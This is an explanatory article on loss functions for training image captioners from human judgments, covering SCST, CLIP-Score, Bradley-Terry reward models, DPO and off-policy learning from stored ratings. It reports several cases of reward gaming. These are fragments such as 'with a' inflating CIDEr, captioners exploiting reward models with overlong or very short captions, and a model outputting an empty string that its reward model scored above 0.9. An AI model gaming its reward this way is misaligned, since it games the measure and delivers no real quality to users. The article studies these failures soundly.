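# Training image captioners on human preference judgments: loss functions and their trade-offs

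## From imitating reference captions to learning from judgments

An image captioner is a program that describes a picture in ordinary language, in anything from a short sentence to a long paragraph. Developers use captioners to tell people what a photograph shows and to supply text for training other systems. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) call detailed captions critical both for models that link images with language and for models that generate images from text.

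Most captioners learn by imitation. People write reference captions for a large set of images, and training raises the probability that the captioner assigns to them. Alternatively, people can judge captions that the captioner produces, and it can be trained on those judgments or on a learned score used in their place. *Re³Cap* (2026) sorts recent work into supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own output. According to *CapRL++* (2026), the best current captioners typically learn by supervised fine-tuning, although the annotations are expensive and the models often memorise particular answers.

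The approaches differ in their loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Its form determines which captions each update makes more or less likely.

### How a captioner produces and copies a caption

A captioner first converts the image into a list of numbers, then produces the caption one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The vocabulary in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) held 10,096 words. The captioner adds one word to the caption and repeats the process until it chooses a special end marker. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial captions and extends them in parallel.

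The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p_\theta(c\mid I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(w_t\mid I,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $c$ is the caption, $w_t$ is its word at position $t$, $T$ is its length, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network. Cross-entropy training takes a reference caption with words $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_T$ and minimises

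$$L_{\text{XE}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w^*_t\mid I,w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1})$$

A reference word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, so the largest corrections go to the words with the lowest probability. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the likelihood of the reference caption. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) trained one of the early neural captioners this way in *Show and Tell*.

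During cross-entropy training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference caption. In use, it predicts from the words it has already generated, including any mistakes. Rennie and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias and note that errors accumulate as the caption grows.

Training on reference captions has two further limits. First, every reference caption carries the same weight, whether it is precise or careless. This matters for web data such as the Conceptual Captions collection, whose roughly 3.3 million training captions are derived from the alternative text on web pages. Second, the loss has no term for bad captions to which the model assigns high probability. Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) make both points in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, and argue that examples of such mistakes provide a useful signal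 that reference captions cannot.

Raising the probability of the reference word at each position lowers the combined probability of all other words, because the probabilities sum to one. But cross-entropy does not distinguish a harmless synonym from the name of an object that is absent from the picture, since neither is the reference word.

Imitation may also be the wrong aim. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, observed that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". The sentence closest to a typical human description is often not the one that people judge best. A captioner could therefore match its references perfectly and still not produce the captions that readers would choose.

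### Training on a score for the whole caption

Suppose that a function $r(c,I)$ gives every caption a reward. It could be a person's rating or an automatic score. The aim is then to maximise the average reward of the captions that the model produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid I)}[r(c,I)]=\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid I)\,r(c,I)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over captions sampled from the current model. Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. The reward of a given caption does not depend on $\theta$; only its probability does. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient becomes

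$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_c r(c,I)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(c\mid I)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,I)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the algorithm that estimates it from samples. REINFORCE needs the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a word-counting program or from a person. In practice, it usually estimates the average from one sampled caption per image.

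One sample gives a noisy estimate. If all rewards are positive, every sampled caption gets a push upwards, the poor ones included, and the model improves only because better captions get larger pushes. Subtracting a baseline $b$ reduces this noise:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(c,I)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I)\big]$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption. The extra term is $b\sum_c\nabla_\theta p_\theta(c\mid I)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid I)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$, because the probabilities of all captions add up to one whatever the parameters. With a baseline, training makes captions that score above it more probable and those that score below it less probable.

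The policy gradient update closely resembles cross-entropy training, since both change the log-probability of a caption. Cross-entropy gives a human-written caption a weight of one, while the policy gradient weights a caption produced by the model by $r-b$, which can be negative. A negative weight provides the penalty that cross-entropy lacks for mistakes the model makes often. However, the weight applies to the whole caption. If the model produces "a cat sitting on a sidewalk" for a picture of a dog, a low reward lowers the probability of "sidewalk" along with "cat", and many samples are needed to separate the two words' effects on the reward.

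### Self-critical sequence training

Self-critical sequence training (SCST), the method that Rennie and colleagues introduced, makes a simple choice of baseline: the reward of the model's own greedy caption $\hat c$ for the same image. For a sampled caption $c^s$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SCST}}=-\big(r(c^s,I)-r(\hat c,I)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c^s\mid I)$$

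If the greedy caption scores 0.9, a sampled caption that scores 1.2 gets a weight of 0.3, and one that scores 0.7 gets a weight of −0.2. The baseline rises as the model improves, and computing it requires only one more caption per image, without a second network to predict rewards.

The reward was CIDEr, the measure of word overlap that Vedantam and colleagues designed. CIDEr reduces words to their stems and compares the candidate caption with each of $m$ reference captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$ on phrases of one to four words:

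$$\text{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)$$

The vector $g^n$ has one entry for each phrase of $n$ words. Each entry is the phrase's share of the sentence multiplied by a rarity weight, which is the logarithm of the number of images divided by the number whose references contain the phrase. A match on "bald eagle" therefore counts for more than a match on "on a". The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when the sentences share no phrases. SCST used CIDEr-D, a variant with safeguards against gaming. Published results use a larger scale, so values above 100 occur.

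Rennie and colleagues tested the method on COCO, which has 113,287 training images with five reference captions each. They started from a model already trained with cross-entropy. The table gives results for their simplest captioner with greedy decoding. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR are other scores for overlap with reference captions.

| Training target | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
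| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 |

Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, while training on METEOR raised only METEOR and left the other three below the cross-entropy model. Improving the trained score can therefore lower others, and CIDEr was a fortunate choice among the scores available. On the official COCO test server, a combination of four SCST models with attention (a mechanism that weights different parts of the image at each word) reached a CIDEr score of 114.7, up from the previous best of 104.9.

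The greedy baseline itself accounted for little of the improvement. For one of the attention models, cross-entropy training gave a CIDEr of about 98. Plain REINFORCE reached 110.4 on average over four runs, REINFORCE with a learned baseline 113.2, and SCST 113.8. Later work kept the scheme but changed the baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaces the greedy caption and reports better results with no extra computation, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) subtracts the mean reward of several captions that beam search finds for the image.

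CIDEr could also be exploited. When Rennie and colleagues left the end marker out of the score, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains, despite CIDEr-D's safeguards. Counting the end marker as a word solved the problem, because every reference contained it and an incomplete sentence did not. In one of their examples, SCST made the simplest captioner's top caption much more probable without making it correct. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the top caption after cross-entropy training was "a couple of bikes parked next to each other", with an average log-probability of −1.01 per word. After SCST it was "a statue of a man on a bike with a building", at −0.38. The attention models did better on the same picture. SCST changed their caption from a garbled phrase about a blue umbrella to "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building".

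With SCST, the model no longer learns to copy the reference captions, but CIDEr still scores each sampled caption by comparing it with them. A correct detail that no annotator mentioned therefore earns no reward, and common phrasing is safe. In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) fault SCST for needing several references per image and for tending to produce less distinctive captions that ignore fine detail.

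CLIP-Score avoids references altogether. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web to convert a matching image and text into similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,I)=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),0\big)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the vector for the caption and $\mathbf{v}$ the vector for the image. They compared it with about 17,000 expert grades for captions in the Flickr8K collection. The rank correlation with the grades (Kendall's tau, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) was 51.2 for CLIP-Score and 43.9 for CIDEr.

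CLIP-Score's advantage shrinks or disappears in other tests. One test paired a true caption with a copy in which one noun phrase had been swapped for a plausible wrong one. CLIP-Score rated the true caption higher in 87.2% of cases, while CIDEr did so in 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four. For pairs of correct human captions, CLIP-Score gave the higher score to the one that most annotators chose only 56.5% of the time, against 65.1% for CIDEr. However, those annotators had seen a reference caption instead of the image, which favours reference-based scores. CLIP-Score is still the more natural candidate for a reward that reflects human judgment, but Moratelli and colleagues found that SCST becomes unstable when it maximises scores of this kind.

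### What people can be asked for, and at what cost

Human feedback on captions comes in four main forms. A rating is a person's score for one caption of one image. A preference pair is two captions of one image, with one marked as better. A correction replaces the faulty part of a caption. A written comment explains in a sentence what is wrong.

Ratings are easy to obtain because research groups already collect them to evaluate their models. Sharma and colleagues reused a dataset in which ten people per caption answered yes or no to "Is this a good caption for the image?", with the average answer as the rating. They argue that rating a caption takes less training and time than writing one, and that evaluations that would happen anyway provide training data at no extra cost. Averaging also reduces the effect of disagreement among raters, which is an advantage over reference captions because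 they can't be averaged in the same way.

A preference pair requires even less from annotators. Vedantam and colleagues argued that people find it easier to say which of two sentences is more similar to a third than to grade similarity from one to five. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A strict rater and a lenient one may also give captions different scores but rank them in the same order. However, a pair doesn't record how much better the preferred caption is, or whether either caption is any good.

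Corrections and comments take much more work. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, collected them in two rounds for captions from a model trained with cross-entropy. In the first round, annotators graded 9,000 captions on a five-step scale from perfect to major errors, and marked 5,150 as containing errors. Of those, 4,174 went to a second round, which Ling and Fidler describe as more detailed and thus more costly. Annotators chose the kind of change needed, wrote a comment, marked the type of mistake, highlighted the faulty phrase, replaced it, and graded the result. They completed this form an average of 2.2 times per image, and their comments averaged eight words. Annotators still disagreed, with some finding no error in captions that others had marked as faulty.

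That work helps locate the error. In 2,664 of the 2,999 cases where something needed replacing, the comment named the wrong word. When the captioner calls a dog a cat, a low rating penalizes the whole sentence, while the comment "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat" identifies the one phrase to change. A policy gradient with a single reward per caption cannot use this information, so Ling and Fidler had to build an additional network that turns comments into rewards for individual phrases.

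Although each judgment costs little to collect, Moratelli and colleagues still considered the supply of human preference data for captioning too small in 2024 to train a reward model. A reward model is a learned function that scores an image and a caption in place of a person.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A policy gradient needs a number for each caption, and a preference pair gives only an order. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. It assumes that each caption has a hidden reward and that the chance of a person preferring caption $c_1$ to caption $c_2$ depends only on the difference:

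$$P(c_1\succ c_2\mid I)=\frac{e^{r(c_1,I)}}{e^{r(c_1,I)}+e^{r(c_2,I)}}=\sigma\big(r(c_1,I)-r(c_2,I)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A caption has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. The model allows for disagreement between raters, but it assumes a consistent scale, so it cannot represent a group of raters that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

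To train a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, one minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

$$L_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(c^+,I)-r_\phi(c^-,I)\big)\big]$$

Here $c^+$ is the preferred caption, $c^-$ is the rejected one, and the average is over the stored pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two captions' rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all captions of an image does not change it. The pairs therefore do not establish whether a caption of one image is better than a caption of another image.

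With a reward model in hand, a developer could apply the policy gradient directly. The trouble is that $r_\phi$ is reliable only for captions like those in its training pairs. *CapRL* (2025) reports that captioners learn to exploit weaknesses in reward models, for instance with overlong or very short captions, an instance of over-optimisation: the learned score continues to rise while real quality falls. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training, written $p_0$:

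$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,I)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0\big),\qquad \text{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0\big)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(c\mid I)}{p_0(c\mid I)}\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every caption the same probability and grows as the current model concentrates on captions to which the starting model gave low probability. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and helps prevent mode collapse, in which the model produces only a few captions with high rewards.

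This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $\beta$ and gather everything under one average, and the quantity to maximise is $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}[\,r/\beta+\log p_0-\log p_\theta\,]$. Now define a new distribution over captions:

$$p^*(c\mid I)=\frac{1}{Z(I)}\,p_0(c\mid I)\,e^{r(c,I)/\beta},\qquad Z(I)=\sum_c p_0(c\mid I)\,e^{r(c,I)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(I)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $p^*$, the quantity to maximise equals $\log Z(I)-\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. Since $Z(I)$ does not depend on $\theta$ and a KL divergence is never negative, this quantity is largest exactly when $p_\theta=p^*$.

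The best captioner under this objective is the starting captioner with its probabilities reweighted. One extra point of reward multiplies a caption's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. A caption that starts with probability zero stays there whatever its reward. The formula has little direct use because $Z(I)$ is a sum over every possible caption, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words. The standard procedure therefore approximates the solution with reinforcement learning, sampling captions from the model throughout training.

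### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the sum and the sampling. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins by solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward:

$$r(c,I)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(c\mid I)}{p_0(c\mid I)}+\beta\log Z(I)$$

They then substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both captions in a pair describe the same image, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(I)$, and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two captioners, with no separate reward. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ gives a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise:

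$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c^+\mid I)}{p_0(c^+\mid I)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c^-\mid I)}{p_0(c^-\mid I)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is the factor by which a caption's probability has changed since the start of training. The loss falls as the preferred caption's factor grows relative to the rejected caption's. DPO papers call $p_0$ the "reference model", which is unrelated to reference captions.

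For the earlier picture of the dog, the starting captioner gives "a dog sitting on a sidewalk" a probability of 0.02 and "a cat sitting on a sidewalk" 0.04, and an annotator prefers the dog caption. Let $\beta=0.5$. Before the first update, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Suppose some updates raise the dog caption's probability to 0.03 and lower the cat caption's to 0.02. The fractions are now 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693. The difference is 1.099, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.549. Since $\sigma(0.549)=0.634$, the captioner's probabilities now imply that a person would choose the dog caption 63% of the time, and the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.634=0.456$.

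DPO can reduce the loss even while lowering the probability of the correct caption. In the same example, suppose the dog caption's probability falls to 0.01 and the cat caption's to 0.0067. The fractions are now one half and one sixth, so their ratio is again three and the loss is again 0.456. The probability that both captions lost has gone to other captions, about which the pair contains no information. The loss also has no natural stopping point when the dataset holds a single vote for each pair, since a larger ratio always lowers it a little more.

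The gradient shows what restrains the process:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(c^-)-\hat r(c^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c^+\mid I)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c^-\mid I)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(c)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c\mid I)}{p_0(c\mid I)}$$

Each update pushes the preferred caption's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front is large when the model's implied rewards rank the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. In the example, it drops from 0.5 to 0.37. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, their language model could degenerate.

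The original DPO tests used only text, with models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of forum posts, with the language model GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time. The figure was 57% for the comparison method, a reward model followed by PPO (a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each step). Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose the DPO summary in 58% of cases. This lead is modest and comes from a different task. The stronger argument for DPO in captioning is practical, since it needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training.

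In its basic form, DPO is off-policy because it trains on stored captions instead of sampling new ones. SCST, which is on-policy, samples from the current model at every step, so it penalises mistakes the model is currently making. The rejected captions in a DPO dataset may come from an older or different captioner. Rafailov and colleagues therefore advise starting from the model that produced the pairs. Where that model is unavailable, they first train the starting model on the preferred outputs by maximum likelihood, which reduces but does not eliminate the mismatch with the original model.

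## Stored human ratings as rewards

DPO learns from stored comparisons, but a captioner can also learn from stored ratings, which research groups usually average for each model and then set aside. Sharma and colleagues, at Google Research and two Korean universities, reused about 130,000 rated captions as training data, alongside the 3.3 million reference captions of Conceptual Captions. To their knowledge, they were the first to train a captioner directly on human caption ratings. The version published at AAAI in 2020 lists Paul Hongsuck Seo as first author.

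A policy gradient needs a reward for each caption it samples, but the dataset holds only 4.5 rated captions per image on average, and a freshly sampled caption is rarely among them. Sharma and colleagues tried an on-policy method, which samples from the captioner and estimates the missing ratings with a reward model. They also tried an off-policy method, which trains on the captions that people rated instead of sampling from the captioner.

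### How volunteers rated the captions

Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, originally collected the ratings to predict caption quality, so that an application could withhold probable mistakes from people who cannot see the image. They drew 16,000 photographs at random from the Open Images collection, removed those with faces, and captioned the rest with several models trained by cross-entropy on Conceptual Captions. The models used greedy decoding or beam search, so every caption in the dataset had a high probability under the model that generated it.

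The raters were unpaid volunteers on a Google crowdsourcing site. Google says they number in the hundreds of thousands and uses the data for image descriptions in its Chrome browser. Ten raters saw each caption and could answer yes, answer no, or skip it. Levinboim and colleagues dropped captions with more than two skips, averaged the eight to ten answers for each of the others, and rounded the average to the nearest eighth. They deliberately left "good" undefined and treated disagreement about its meaning as part of the signal, since a caption with nine yes votes is probably better than one with five.

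For one photograph, the caption "the table in the room" received a rating of 0.75 and "a young girl with a book and a cat on the table" received 0. For another, "cat lying on the grass" received 0.75 and "a tiger in the grass" received 0.25. "Person and her husband take a walk" received 0.125. A phrase like that could come from web text whose writer knew the couple. Cross-entropy training rewards a captioner for reproducing it, while the ratings penalise it.

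Accept-or-reject ratings are much less sensitive to omission. *Validated Image Caption Rating Dataset* (Narins, Scott and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as "street art on the sidewalk", which all ten volunteers accepted although it leaves out salient parts of the image. Such a caption already has the maximum rating of 1, so adding the missing details cannot raise it. Narins and colleagues proposed a five-level scale that defines accuracy and completeness, and they trained their raters to use it.

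The averages are also noisy. Two of the captioning models produced identical captions for 509 images, and mostly different volunteers rated the two copies four weeks apart. The two averages differed by at most 0.25 in 85% of cases, and the standard deviation of the difference was 0.212. Levinboim and colleagues describe the ratings as stable, but this standard deviation is close to the 0.224 that chance alone would produce if two groups of ten people voted independently on a caption that half of all raters like. Each average therefore has an error of about 0.15, enough to make the order of captions with similar scores unreliable.

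Published counts of the dataset differ. Levinboim and colleagues list 58,354 training captions in version 1.0, while Sharma and colleagues report about 130,000, plus roughly 7,000 each for validation and testing. Sharma and colleagues probably used a larger release, since Narins and colleagues give a similar total of 140,000.

### Scoring new captions with a reward model

The on-policy method begins by training a reward model $\tilde r_\phi$ to predict the ratings. It minimises the mean squared error over the $N$ rated captions:

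$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\tilde r_\phi(c_i,I_i)-r_i\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the average human rating of caption $c_i$ for image $I_i$. This reward model learns a common scale from 0 to 1, unlike one trained on preference pairs, so it can give low scores to every caption of a difficult image.

The captioner then samples a caption $c$, and the predicted rating takes the place of the human one in the policy gradient:

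$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[(\tilde r_\phi(c,I)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ is a moving average of recent predicted ratings. Training therefore raises the probability of any caption whose predicted rating is above $b$, regardless of how a person would rate it.

The reward model combined the captioner's image features with a representation of the caption from BERT, a pretrained language network. On held-out rated captions, its predictions had a rank correlation with human ratings close to the 0.519 that Levinboim and colleagues reported for their best predictor. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. That result may be good enough to filter out poor captions. But the held-out captions came from the same kind of models and decoding as the training captions, so the test did not measure how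 the reward model scores a sentence fragment or an empty string.

### Training only on rated captions

The off-policy method uses importance sampling, a way to compute an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $q(c\mid I)$ be the distribution that supplies the captions. Multiplying and dividing each term of the policy gradient by $q$ leaves the total unchanged:

$$\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid I)\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(c\mid I)}{q(c\mid I)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I)\right]$$

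The fraction is the importance weight. If $q$ supplies a caption ten times as often as the captioner would produce it, the weight is 0.1, which compensates for the excess. The identity holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every caption that the captioner might produce. Sharma and colleagues therefore chose a mixture:

$$q(c\mid I)=(1-\epsilon)\,p_D(c\mid I)+\epsilon\,U(c)$$

Here $p_D$ is a distribution over the image's rated captions, $U$ is the uniform distribution over all captions, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A caption drawn from $U$ almost always lacks a rating. Sharma and colleagues give unrated captions a reward of $b$, so $r-b=0$ and these captions have no effect on the update.

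This assignment changes what the method optimises. Writing $D(I)$ for the set of rated captions of image $I$, all other terms vanish, and since $p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta=\nabla p_\theta$, the expected gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{off}}=\nabla_\theta\sum_{c\in D(I)}p_\theta(c\mid I)\,\big(r(c,I)-b\big)$$

Sharma and colleagues set $b$ to the average rating in the dataset, so a below-average rating counts against a caption.

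In the ordinary policy gradient, the baseline does not affect the average gradient. Here it changes the objective, because the probabilities of the rated captions alone have no fixed sum. Lowering $b$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the total probability of the rated captions to the objective, which rewards the model for copying stored captions regardless of their ratings. Later work on language models found related effects. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a shifted baseline can act as an extra term for imitating the stored data, which keeps the model near outputs that the data covers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that the baseline also affects the average gradient when importance weights are capped.

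The importance weight determines how strongly each rating affects training. Suppose that the average rating is 0.5 and that the cat photograph has three rated captions, each of which $q$ supplies about a third of the time. If the captioner gives "a tiger in the grass" a probability of 0.02, the importance weight is 0.06. Multiplying this by the caption's rating minus the average, $0.25-0.5$, gives a total weight of −0.015. Once training has cut the probability to 0.002, the total weight is only −0.0015. Without the importance weight, it would stay at −0.25, and the loss could fall without limit as the log-probability approached minus infinity.

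The same factor makes it hard for the captioner to learn good captions that it is unlikely to generate. If it assigns a probability of one in a million to a caption with a perfect rating, the update is negligible. Cross-entropy, by contrast, makes its largest corrections where the probability is lowest. The off-policy method is therefore better at shifting probability among captions to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability than at introducing new ones.

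*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) had earlier addressed a similar problem in machine translation, training a system on feedback about an older system's output. Commercial systems show users only their most probable translation, so the records cover few alternatives. Lawrence and colleagues added correction terms that prevented degenerate solutions and gained up to 2 BLEU points in simulations. The Caption-Quality data has the same limitation because all its captions came from greedy decoding or beam search, but several models captioned each image, which adds some variety.

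### The added cross-entropy term

As with DPO, the judgments do not determine where the probability taken from a bad caption goes. Sharma and colleagues fill this gap by continuing to train on reference captions. For both methods, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\alpha J(\theta)+L_{\text{XE}}(\theta)$$

where $J$ is the on-policy or off-policy objective on rated data, $L_{\text{XE}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss on Conceptual Captions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the policy gradient. With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary cross-entropy training. As $\alpha$ grows, the rewards increasingly outweigh the reference captions.

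Sharma and colleagues added the cross-entropy term to prevent overfitting to the much smaller ratings dataset. It works similarly to the KL penalty, but it pulls the captioner towards the reference captions instead of the starting model, so the captioner also keeps learning any recurring faults in those captions. In off-policy training, half of each batch came from Conceptual Captions and half from the rated captions.

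### Two human evaluations

The starting captioner was a Transformer whose design had produced the best single-model score in a public captioning challenge. Besides the two policy gradient methods, Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler use of the ratings. They added only the well-rated captions to the reference captions and continued training with cross-entropy. A rating threshold of 0.5 added about 72,000 captions, and a threshold of 0.7 added about 51,000.

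All five models captioned the same 1,000 test images from Open Images, none of which appeared in the ratings dataset. In the first evaluation, six people per caption answered the same yes-or-no question as the volunteers. Sharma and colleagues report the share of yes votes and the share of captions that won a majority.

In the second evaluation, three professional raters saw each new caption beside the starting model's caption, in random order and without labels. They judged which was more useful to someone who cannot see the image, which had fewer mistakes, and which had better language. "Much better" counted as 1, "slightly better" as 0.5 and "equal" as 0, with negative values when the starting model's caption won. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

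| Model | Yes votes | Majority yes | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.23 ± 0.60 | 66.30 ± 1.49 | – | – | – |
| With captions above 0.5 | 66.68 ± 0.61 | 66.50 ± 1.48 | 1.78 ± 0.85 | 0.18 ± 0.49 | 0.10 ± 0.28 |
| With captions above 0.7 | 65.83 ± 0.62 | 65.20 ± 1.51 | 0.70 ± 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 0.23 ± 0.15 |
| On-policy | 65.97 ± 0.61 | 66.40 ± 1.48 | −0.33 ± 0.90 | −0.35 ± 0.62 | 0.08 ± 0.20 |
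| Off-policy | 68.42 ± 0.61 | 69.70 ± 1.46 | 7.45 ± 1.06 | 5.90 ± 0.80 | 1.69 ± 0.31 |

Only the off-policy model improved clearly. Its share of yes votes rose from 66.23% to 68.42%, and 34 more of its 1,000 captions won a majority. (The paper prints the first gain as 3.19 points, which does not match the two scores.)

The error ranges make the first evaluation look more decisive than it is. Sharma and colleagues call them confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, which recomputes a result on random redraws of the data, but they are the size of one standard error. For 1,000 captions with a 66.3% success rate, that is $\sqrt{0.663\times0.337/1000}=0.0149$, or 1.49 points. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, the gain in majority votes is only about 1.6 standard errors. Both models captioned the same images, so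 the true comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this.

The side-by-side results are much firmer, with gains of five to seven times the reported error. The gains are still modest, and fluency changed least. The 7.45% average for informativeness would result if the new caption were slightly better in 15% of judgments and equal in the rest.

These gains went beyond what the volunteers were asked to rate. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a single rating for "goodness" carries information about usefulness, accuracy and language. Part of the gain in usefulness may come from the gain in accuracy, because a wrong caption is of little use to someone who cannot see the image. In their examples, the off-policy model often corrected unsupported qualifiers, such as "half" in "half marathon" and "most beautiful" for a flower. This fits the ratings, which are more reliably low for captions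 with unsupported detail than for captions that leave something out.

### Did the low ratings make the difference?

Sharma and colleagues attribute the off-policy model's advantage over the cross-entropy variants to its use of negative feedback. Earlier models had already given the well-rated captions high probability, so training on those captions mostly reinforced existing behaviour. More than half of the captions from the cross-entropy variants were identical to the starting model's, compared with less than 16% for the off-policy model, which supports this explanation.

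But rated captions also made up a much smaller share of the variants' training data. The extra captions amounted to 2.2% and 1.5% of the original training set, while rated captions filled half of every off-policy batch. If the variants sampled evenly from their merged data, they trained on rated captions less than a twentieth as often. Their learning rate was also one hundredth of the starting model's, which made large changes less likely. A fairer control would fill half of each batch with well-rated captions and train on those with cross-entropy. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using low ratings from the benefit of training on rated data more often.

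The rated images also come from the same source as the test images, Open Images, while Conceptual Captions uses images from across the web. Off-policy training may therefore have helped the captioner adapt to the kind of photograph in the test. The on-policy method also trained on the rated images but gained nothing, so exposure to them was not enough by itself.

### The same caption for every image

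Sharma and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and repeated the side-by-side evaluation on 200 of the test images. With a very small $\alpha$, neither method changed the captions much. Larger values improved the off-policy model on all three questions and made the on-policy model worse. At $\alpha=100$, the on-policy model gave every image the same ill-formed caption, such as an empty string or a lone full stop, and the reward model scored these captions above 0.9.

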